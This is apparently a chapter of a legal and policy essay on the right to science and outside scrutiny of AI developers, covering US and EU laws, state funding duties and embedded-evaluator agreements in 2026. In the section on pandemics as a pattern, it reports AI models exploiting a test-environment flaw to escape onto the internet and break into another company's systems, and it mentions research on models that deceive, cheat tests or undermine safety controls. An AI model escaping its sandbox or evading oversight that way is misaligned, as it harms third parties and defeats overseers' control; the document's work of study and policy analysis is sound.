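### Laws that require outside scrutiny

Several laws and codes now call for some outside scrutiny of powerful technology companies, though they differ on who may conduct it. None is based on the right to science. The European rules are meant to control what EU law calls systemic risks, and the American frontier AI laws are meant mainly to control catastrophic risks.

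| Law or code | Who gets access | To what | Who decides | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data held by very large platforms and search engines | A national regulator | Yes |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluators | The model, with "appropriate" access | Mostly the developer | Yes, for companies that sign |
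| California, SB 53 | The public and state officials | Published safety documents, plus incident reports for officials | The law sets the topics and the developer writes the documents | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No, due in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A hired auditor | All materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit | The developer picks the auditor and the law sets the access | No, audits start in January 2028 |
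| California, SB 813 | Auditors approved by the state | Whatever the agreed audit covers | The developer decides whether to have an audit | Signed, but not yet operating |

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to what Marta wants. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding and make their results public free of charge. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data. The company can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides. So the EU has found a workable answer to the objections about property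 and secrecy, at least for platforms. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the article does not cover AI models as such.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A developer can therefore argue that a short look at a nearly finished model is appropriate. The paper also reports that evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time.

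California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

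But SB 53 does not require an audit, and a developer can comply by stating truthfully that no outsider evaluated its model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that an earlier California bill would have required annual audits by independent assessors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain some power to check the companies' claims. The paper presents the law as partly a way to produce evidence for later laws. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Outside researchers benefit from SB 53 mainly through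 what companies publish. They can compare a company's promises with its published results, but they can't demand to see the underlying material.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The legislature had originally included an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

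Illinois became the first state to require audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents that the developer has published only in part. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read on its premises, restrict notes and copies, and require confidentiality. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must then publish the audit report and justify any redactions.

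This is the deepest access any of the American laws provides, and it shows that a legislature can give an auditor access to a developer's files without exposing them to competitors. But the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed a framework it wrote itself. A developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditor's job does not include investigating new scientific questions, and having such a question would not qualify Marta to apply for it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so she could not go to court over a poor audit either.

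Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan, backed by the nonprofit Fathom, under which companies could volunteer for certification by licensed independent panels and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. The first version of California's SB 813, which would have set this up, stalled in 2025. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed a new version in September 2026, together with a law that creates a register of AI auditors.

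Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that can audit AI systems. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers are not obliged to hire one. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. This is more cautious than the original bargain, because certification alone does not protect a company from liability, but it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit. The criteria for choosing the organisations are not due until 2027 at the earliest, and the register of auditors does not start until 2029.

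California may go further. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory verification and on auditors who work inside AI companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, December 2026) describes a proposed law, the Assure Act, that would require such auditors and extend the state's rules to more companies.

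Marta works in Spain, so Article 40 is the only one of these laws that might give her any of the developer's internal data, and only if the EU treats the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, she would have to persuade a regulator that the company's training records and internal reports count as data she needs to study a systemic risk. If the regulator disagreed, she could still read what the developer publishes under California law and wait for the first redacted audit from Illinois.

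## State duties to fund safety research and share its results

Marta may never see the developer's records, but her government could pay for research that does not need them, or set up a public body to test the models. A claim for either would rest on the state's duty to fulfil the right to science. This duty is easier to establish than a duty to open a company's files, because the Covenant binds states directly. But it is vaguer, because governments can largely choose which research to support.

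### What the duty to fulfil covers

In paragraph 16 of General Comment 25, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights links the steps required by Article 15(2) to the availability of science, meaning that scientific progress is "actually taking place". It says that States should spend their own resources on this and coordinate the efforts of others. The Committee also asks for strong research infrastructure and, in paragraphs 45 and 46, for grants and investment through the national budget. It does not mention computing clusters, but they are necessary infrastructure for anyone studying the internal workings of a large AI model.

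These duties do not single out AI safety, but the Committee's discussion of neglected diseases in paragraphs 61 and 62 could support a more specific claim. The Committee says that companies invest little in these diseases because treating them is not profitable, so states should fund the research where it matters for economic, social and cultural rights. AI developers fund a lot of safety research because unreliable models are bad for business, but they have less reason to fund studies that might delay a release or that examine harms to people who are not their customers. Those studies have the same funding problem as research on neglected diseases. The Committee also suggests rewards that do not depend on sales. For example, a state could offer a prize for a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities.

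There is little doubt that more research is needed. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

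### What is due now, and how to show a failure

States must meet their duties related to research funding at different times. They may reach adequate funding gradually, but the Committee says in paragraph 23 that the steps towards it should be "deliberate, concrete and targeted".

| What the state owes | When | What would show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy for science, made with public participation | As a priority | There is no strategy, and the state cannot show that it made every reasonable effort |
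| Public grants and computing without discrimination | At once | The rules shut out qualified applicants because of their sex or national origin, for example |
| No backward steps without strong justification | At once | The state closes a programme that research needs and cannot show that this was necessary and proportionate |
| Public access to findings and data that the state paid for | No timetable given, but lack of money is a weak excuse | Results stay secret without a good reason |
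| Adequate funding and infrastructure | Gradually, using the maximum of available resources | The state had the means but made little or no progress |

The last failure is the hardest to prove because no treaty sets the share of a budget that should go to science, let alone to AI safety. In paragraph 88, the Committee tells states to adopt indicators, benchmarks and time frames, so the best evidence against a government would be that it missed its own targets. The failure would be harder to prove against a government that set no targets, although that government would have ignored paragraph 88.

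Cuts are easier to challenge. The Committee's examples of backward steps include removing programmes that the development of science needs and changing policy in ways that reduce international collaboration. If Britain closed the AI Security Institute to save money, it would have to justify the closure. It would have a good justification if a new regulator was doing the institute's work. Oddly, a state that closes an institute therefore has more to explain than one that never opened one.

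### Whether AI safety is a basic need

One core obligation in paragraph 52 requires states to give priority in public spending to research where scientific progress is most needed "in health, food and other basic needs". A health minister could cite this to justify moving money from a study of deceptive AI to a malaria vaccine.

Some AI safety research is also health research, such as Marta's work on dangerous doses or tests of the systems that hospitals use. Research on errors by AI that helps decide who receives welfare benefits would concern another Covenant right, the right to social security.

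The case for funding research on how a future model might escape human control is less direct. Such a catastrophe would deprive people of health, food and everything else, but so could an asteroid impact or nuclear war, so this does not settle which research should be funded first. A better argument starts from the Committee's reference to the need for scientific progress, which is different from the size of the problem. Hunger is an enormous problem, but much of it persists for reasons other than a lack of scientific knowledge. The AI Security Institute's warning concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. This gives research on controlling AI a plausible claim to some priority, though the strength of that claim depends on the same uncertain forecasts of harm.

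Paragraph 52 probably favours testing AI in hospitals and welfare offices, which often competes with more speculative work. The conflict is sharper in poor countries. In paragraph 48, the Committee says all states should contribute to developing science, and that advising poor states to do only applied research widens the gap in knowledge and power. Peru should not have to leave the study of AI to Britain and the United States, but it would be hard to criticise Peru for funding a tuberculosis laboratory first.

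### What governments provide in 2026

Britain is a useful case because it has ratified the Covenant and publishes some of its spending. Its AI Security Institute reports an annual budget of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project. In California, SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster.

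The same British package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. This may be sensible for a laboratory that mainly uses AI as a tool. But if a state funded safety testing this way, the testers would depend on the companies they were testing, and the state would at least have to disclose the conflict of interest.

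Government announcements can also make it hard to tell how much money goes to safety research. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes another £500 million in the Budget, but this covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of advanced AI. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries that have built similar institutes, including France and Japan. However, Xanthaki (2024) found that scientific institutions in general were underfunded.

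### Whether a government institute is enough

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it might find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. This is close to what the duty to fulfil is meant to achieve, since a public body tested a dangerous system that almost no outsider could study and told people what it found.

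But the institute could do this only because Anthropic agreed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the institute test new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. A foreign government can also obstruct testing. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

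These events do not put Britain in breach of the Covenant. The institute is a deliberate, concrete and targeted step, and the Committee does not say anywhere that a public research body must have compulsory powers. Voluntary access also has advantages, because a developer may show more to a research partner than to an inspector who could punish it. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker says that developers had given British and American government testers "deep system access" by 2025.

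The voluntary arrangement becomes harder to defend once the state knows that access can disappear. If research must actually take place, an institute with excellent staff and no models to test does not provide much. Several British bodies have asked for something firmer:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).
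- In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy.
- The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the journalist Paul Sandle in August that the government would look at regulation if it came to seem useful.

A British law would also have limits. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not cover a model that an American company used only internally. If a smaller country set the same condition, developers might not sell there. One could still reasonably ask Britain to show that it had considered a law and had a reason for waiting.

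Secrecy is a separate problem, because the Committee wants state-funded findings and data to be open to the public, and taxpayers fund the institute. An institute that reported only to ministers and developers might make everyone safer, but it would not spread scientific knowledge. The British institute publishes a good deal, including studies of models that cheat in tests. Yet it published its recent letter on the growing risks because the Prime Minister asked it to make the briefing public, and another prime minister might have kept it private. Some details should stay secret for security reasons. To show readers how much it was withholding, the institute could still publish which models it had tested, what kind of access it had, and whether anyone had asked it to withhold or delay a result.

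Even a well-equipped and open institute would meet only part of the duty. It would be independent of the developers but not of the government, which may want the AI industry to grow. It would also give Marta no opportunity to do research herself, and the Committee wants states to support participation in science as well as its results. A state that relied only on its institute would need to explain why it gave outsiders no grants or computing time.

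### Who owes cooperation to whom

Most countries have no comparable institute, so it matters to the nurse in Lima whether Britain must share what its institute learns. Article 15(4) offers weak support for such a duty because its wording is deliberately mild. But in paragraph 77, the Committee combines it with Article 2 of the Covenant and Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter to find a "reinforced" duty to cooperate.

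Legal scholars who welcome this duty still find the Committee's account of it unclear. Achermann and Besson, in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, object that the Committee announces a duty but then mostly writes that states "should" do things, which leaves it uncertain whether they must. They add that the Committee does not work out who has to cooperate with whom. Besson, the sole author of the introduction to a later book, *International cooperation under the human right to science*, reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has since endorsed the duty in a 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency.

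Besson's own argument relies more on the nature of science than on the wording of Article 15(4). Researchers need colleagues and results from other countries, and many of the dangers of science cross borders, so no state can protect its people's right alone. Besson distinguishes duties from responsibilities. A state owes duties to the people under its jurisdiction, who can claim them as a right. Others who can help, including foreign states, international organisations and companies, have responsibilities that they do not owe to any particular person, though states owe theirs to one another.

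On this account, the nurse could complain if Peru never asked Britain for its test methods or never joined an exchange open to it. She has no claim of her own against Britain, because Britain has no jurisdiction over her, but Peru could object that Britain was failing in its responsibility to support other states. This partly answers O'Neill's question about who has wronged the nurse, although she still has no way to make Britain act.

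Besson also insists that the duty is mutual, and criticises the Committee for crudely dividing the world into developed states that give and developing states that receive. Peruvian hospitals, for example, could record how a chatbot fails when patients describe their symptoms in Quechua, which testers in London would probably never discover. Besson warns that if cooperation isn't mutual, the dominant kind of science can absorb everyone else's. Exporting an English-language safety test unchanged would be a small example of this.

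Dividing the work among states is harder. Besson mentions capacity, control, causation and need among the possible criteria. For AI, these criteria point to different countries, since Britain has capacity, the United States has control over several leading developers, and Peru has need. Achermann and Besson conclude that states have a duty to build international institutions to specify and divide the duties. They note that the Venice Statement of 2009 mentioned a duty to establish scientific institutions, and that the Committee left it out. Their proposal would solve the problem, but states have not accepted that they are obliged to carry it out.

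### Pandemics as a pattern for AI incidents

The Committee is most specific about cooperation in paragraph 82, on pandemics. Before an outbreak, states should share information about dangerous pathogens. When one begins, they should warn others early and, if it spreads, share the best knowledge and treatments. Afterwards, they should support research into what went wrong. The Committee does not apply this to AI. Paragraph 81 mentions AI, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. However, that paragraph also gives a general reason for cooperation that does apply to AI, which is that states cannot deal with the most acute technological risks separately.

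The incidents of summer 2026 show how a similar system might help. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes how OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking ability, used an unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Sandle reports that within days Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins at three companies, and in August Meta disclosed a case in which a mistake in an outside firm's test setup had let a model onto the internet. A prompt warning about the earliest incident might have led others to check their own test environments. It is unclear whether the warning would have come in time to prevent any of the later incidents, because companies may disclose an incident long after it happens.

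One weakness of the comparison with pandemics is that doctors in public hospitals can notice an unusual disease, but an AI incident may be visible only on a company's own computers. A government cannot warn others about an incident it doesn't know about, so states would first have to require developers to report incidents to them. California already requires this for critical safety incidents, while the House of Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting as one of Britain's gaps.

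Unlike a health authority facing a virus, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, so telling the developer is more urgent than telling 190 governments. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and warning governments becomes much more important. An AI warning can also be dangerous in itself, because someone who reads exactly how a model escaped its controls may be able to repeat the escape.

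Health officials have the World Health Organization (WHO), whose role the Committee calls fundamental, but no international body has a comparable role for AI. Even with the WHO, states did not share freely during COVID-19. Xanthaki notes that in 2023 a UN committee expressed concern that Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had withheld intellectual property rights for vaccines and medical technologies. Besson finds that the WHO's 2025 pandemic agreement still did not free scientific cooperation from intellectual property law. States that would not share vaccine technology during a pandemic may be even less willing to share details of AI systems that they regard as strategic assets.

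A workable system could require less than the pandemic model does. A short alert could state what kind of AI system was involved, what it did, whether the danger continues and whom to contact, without disclosing the AI model's internal details. The nearest official proposal is the "Manchester Compact", an agreement sought by Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Developers would quickly report incidents and be open with governments and the public about risks. The Prime Minister's Office has not explained whether a government that received a report would have to pass it on to other states. If it did not have to, the nurse's government might learn of a dangerous fault from the news.

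### Exchange between institutes and the UN panel

National institutes already share some of their work. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement between the British and American institutes to test models jointly, exchange research and staff, and share access to models. By July 2026 they had jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. An international network of institutes met in Seoul the same month to work on common evaluation methods.

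Britain also wants to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and the Prime Minister has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries. These are the kinds of steps paragraph 77 calls for. But a government can choose its partners and withdraw from the exchange, as the White House's temporary block on British testing showed. The Committee would treat a policy change that reduced scientific collaboration as a backward step needing justification, and export controls raise a similar question. The United States, however, has not accepted the treaty.

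Test methods are easier to share than access to models, because the institute that wrote a test can publish it without the developer's permission. A country with a small team could then run the test on any model it can buy, but not on an unreleased one. Some tests would also lose their value if developers trained models on the published questions.

The UN offers a broader route through the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, and its annual report is not meant to prescribe policy. It could give Peru a reliable account of the evidence without requiring Peru to build an institute. Sharing evidence this way fits the Committee's demand that states share the best scientific knowledge.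 But the panel does not inspect developers or issue emergency alerts, and it cannot summarise important findings that companies or national institutes keep to themselves.

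## Whether AI developers have duties of their own

The British institute and the UN panel can learn about an unreleased model only if its developer cooperates. States could require developers by law to cooperate, but most have not. Without such a law, does a developer have any duties of its own under the right to science?

### How human rights law reaches companies

Because only states can join the Covenant, it affects companies through national law. If Spain protected research freedom by banning retaliation against researchers like Marta, her chatbot's developer would have to comply. Lawyers call this an indirect effect of the treaty. The company's legal duty would come from the Spanish statute and would end if parliament repealed it.

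Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of a private body that exercises governmental powers or acts under the state's direction or control. If Spain let a private auditor decide which AI models may go on sale, and the auditor used that power to stop Marta from publishing, Spain might be responsible. A developer that runs its own tests for its own reasons is not exercising governmental power.

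Some of the UN's wording is broader. In the preamble to the Universal Declaration, the General Assembly asks "every individual and every organ of society" to promote human rights. A company is presumably an organ of society, but the preamble does not specify what it would have to do. Under Article 5(1) of the Covenant, no state, group or person has a right to act with the aim of destroying other people's rights. A developer therefore could not use its own freedom of research to justify ending everyone else's, but declining to open a file is much less serious than that.

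In paragraph 75 of General Comment 25, the Committee says that states should legally require private bodies, especially big technology companies, to carry out human rights due diligence. This means continually finding, preventing and accounting for their effects on human rights. In paragraph 84, the Committee says that states must regulate and monitor the multinational companies they can control, even when those companies act abroad, and must provide remedies for victims. Neither paragraph mentions outside safety testing, and paragraph 75 is mainly about discrimination and accountability.

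A due diligence law could still support AI safety research, because a developer cannot account for its effects on people without finding out what they are. A regulator could ask to see the tests and penalise a company that had not run any. But the developer could comply by having its own staff run the tests instead of independent researchers. The United States also has the most control over OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has not ratified the Covenant. Some European states have begun to require due diligence from companies. Spain could require it of any developer that sells there, though it would find it much harder to check work done in San Francisco.

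### Three views of what a company owes

On the narrowest view, a developer has no duties under the right to science beyond obeying the law. Companies did not agree to the Covenant, and nobody elected them to decide which rights deserve money and attention. Giving them a government's duties could also give the government an excuse to neglect its own. Peru's government, for example, might tell the nurse in Lima, whose hospital uses an untested American model, to complain to the developer.

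This view is correct about the treaty, but it is hard to accept as an account of what companies may do to people. A developer that closes Marta's account can stop her research as effectively as a prosecutor could, even though the developer never signed the treaty. Most people think they owe it to one another not to interfere in this way without a good reason.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out an intermediate position. States have a duty to protect human rights, while companies have a responsibility to respect them. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm it is involved in. This responsibility covers all the rights in the Covenant and applies even where the state neglects its own duties, so it extends to American developers. But the Guiding Principles are not a treaty and create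 no new legal obligations.

For Marta, respect would mean that the developer does not ban her for publishing an awkward result. It would not normally mean that the developer gives her its training records, because respect mainly means not interfering. The Guiding Principles go somewhat further on due diligence. A company whose activities could cause severe harm should report formally on how it deals with that risk, with enough information for others to judge whether its response is adequate, though it may still protect legitimate commercial secrets. A developer that announced only that its model had passed its tests would fall short of this standard, although applying the standard to AI safety testing is an inference.

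A developer might also have a duty simply because it has created a danger and holds the only evidence about it. Theranos, an American company, sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops of blood. Doctors and patients relied on results from machines that outside scientists could not examine, and the technology did not work as the company claimed. A jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. But patients would have had a complaint even if Holmes had sincerely believed in the machines, because they bore the risk and had no way to check whether the machines worked. An honest AI developer can also expose people to risks they have no way to check.

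This duty comes from the ordinary wrong of exposing people to danger. As with the map of the buried waste, the right to science also entitles people to more than the company's own assurances. It is also clear who owes the duty, so O'Neill's objection is weak here.

A developer that creates a danger has to look for evidence of it as well as share what it finds. Similarly, a landlord who never inspects a balcony is no less responsible when it collapses. If developers only had to share evidence, they could raise the serious objection that the duty rewards ignorance, because a careful company that tests its models would find evidence of danger and have to share it, while a careless competitor would have nothing to share.

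The duty applies only to evidence of serious danger, not to everything a scientist might want to know, and the developer could fulfil it by showing the evidence to a competent assessor it does not control. The Guiding Principles have much wider official support, but the argument from danger gives a developer a stronger reason to give an outsider access.

### The promises of September 2026

In autumn 2026, the leading developers promised to give outsiders access, though no human rights law required it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Under the proposal, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished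 models. Amodei said that Anthropic would do this whether or not others did.

Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The pledge followed the release of details about how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

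Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known researchers in AI. They set five minimum conditions:

- Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
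- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as privacy and security, and only through a process with a time limit.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

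The conditions on editorial control and retaliation closely match the protection of independent judgement in paragraph 13 of General Comment 25. The condition on access goes well beyond the general comment. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which wanted this access for themselves, but that does not make the conditions unreasonable.

### What the agreements allow

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's stated reason is close to the argument from danger. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outside evaluators can examine that information and tell the public what they conclude.

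OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
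| Access | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and records | A handful of models, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Substantive talks with pre-approved staff, and with others once OpenAI is involved | On-site work, with no promise of interviews in the published terms |
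| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI may request redactions, and remarks by staff need confirmation | OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that quotes Anthropic's announcement, describes the terms for METR. Anthropic may redact material including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are considerably better than those for METR's earlier review, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

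OpenAI also gave up some control. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and one extract made even the terms of the agreement confidential. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

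Under the November agreements, evaluators can at least tell readers about the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the arrangement. Transluce plans to report what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The ban on reporting results about internal-only models is more troubling. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but that it may publish results only on released models. The ban therefore covers the models that other outsiders cannot test themselves. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone other than the managers will have a chance to act on them, but the public will not know whether any action was needed.

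The rule on staff remarks could also cause trouble. Suppose an OpenAI engineer casually tells Apollo's team that the company dropped a test after a model failed it. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. The rule has a sensible purpose, since casual remarks can be wrong. Apollo may also tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something, but they would learn only that Apollo had left something out, not that OpenAI had dropped a test.

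The other two organisations at OpenAI have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a study of the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI watch and debug its training. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does less to help the public check what OpenAI says about them.

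### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say the November programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because staff point out what evaluators have overlooked. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

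OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The industry has not agreed on a standard, and a company with good intentions might sensibly begin with a short trial. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. But the evaluators' open letter had offered detailed conditions two months earlier, including a published standard for the terms on which evaluators work. The lack of an agreed standard also doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz reasonably concludes that the programme is welcome but does not fulfil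 the pledge.

Neither the Covenant nor the Guiding Principles clearly required OpenAI to offer employee-like access, so a human rights lawyer would find it difficult to call the shortfall a violation. The argument from danger is a better basis for criticism. If an internal model poses a serious risk to outsiders, a company that shows the evidence only to people who must keep it confidential meets its duty only if those people, or the board committee that hears from them, can make the company act.

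### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

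The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to NPR, Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They later worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators, which Korbak called "an awkward overpromise" in November.

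The two accounts may describe the same conduct. OpenAI and Korbak could sincerely disagree about whether a message to METR was an unauthorised disclosure or something the job required. The public evidence is not enough to determine who was right.

Paragraph 13 protects researchers' independent judgement and their freedom to share analysis, but it does not entitle an employee to ignore every confidentiality rule. If the researchers disclosed secrets that had nothing to do with safety, or ignored a safe way to raise their concerns, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. But if it dismissed them for giving an evaluator information relevant to its investigation, it punished the kind of exchange that makes outside evaluation useful.

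Even then, paragraph 13 would not bind OpenAI directly, but it would give a state bound by the Covenant a reason to protect the researchers, perhaps by letting an employment court consider whether the confidentiality rule left them a reasonable way to report dangers. The United States has no such duty under the Covenant, though California's SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that respected research freedom could have asked someone independent to review the dismissals. It could also tell its staff in writing what they may share with evaluators, because engineers who remember the dismissals may otherwise say very little.

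### What a duty would add to a promise

These promises have some political weight because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord.
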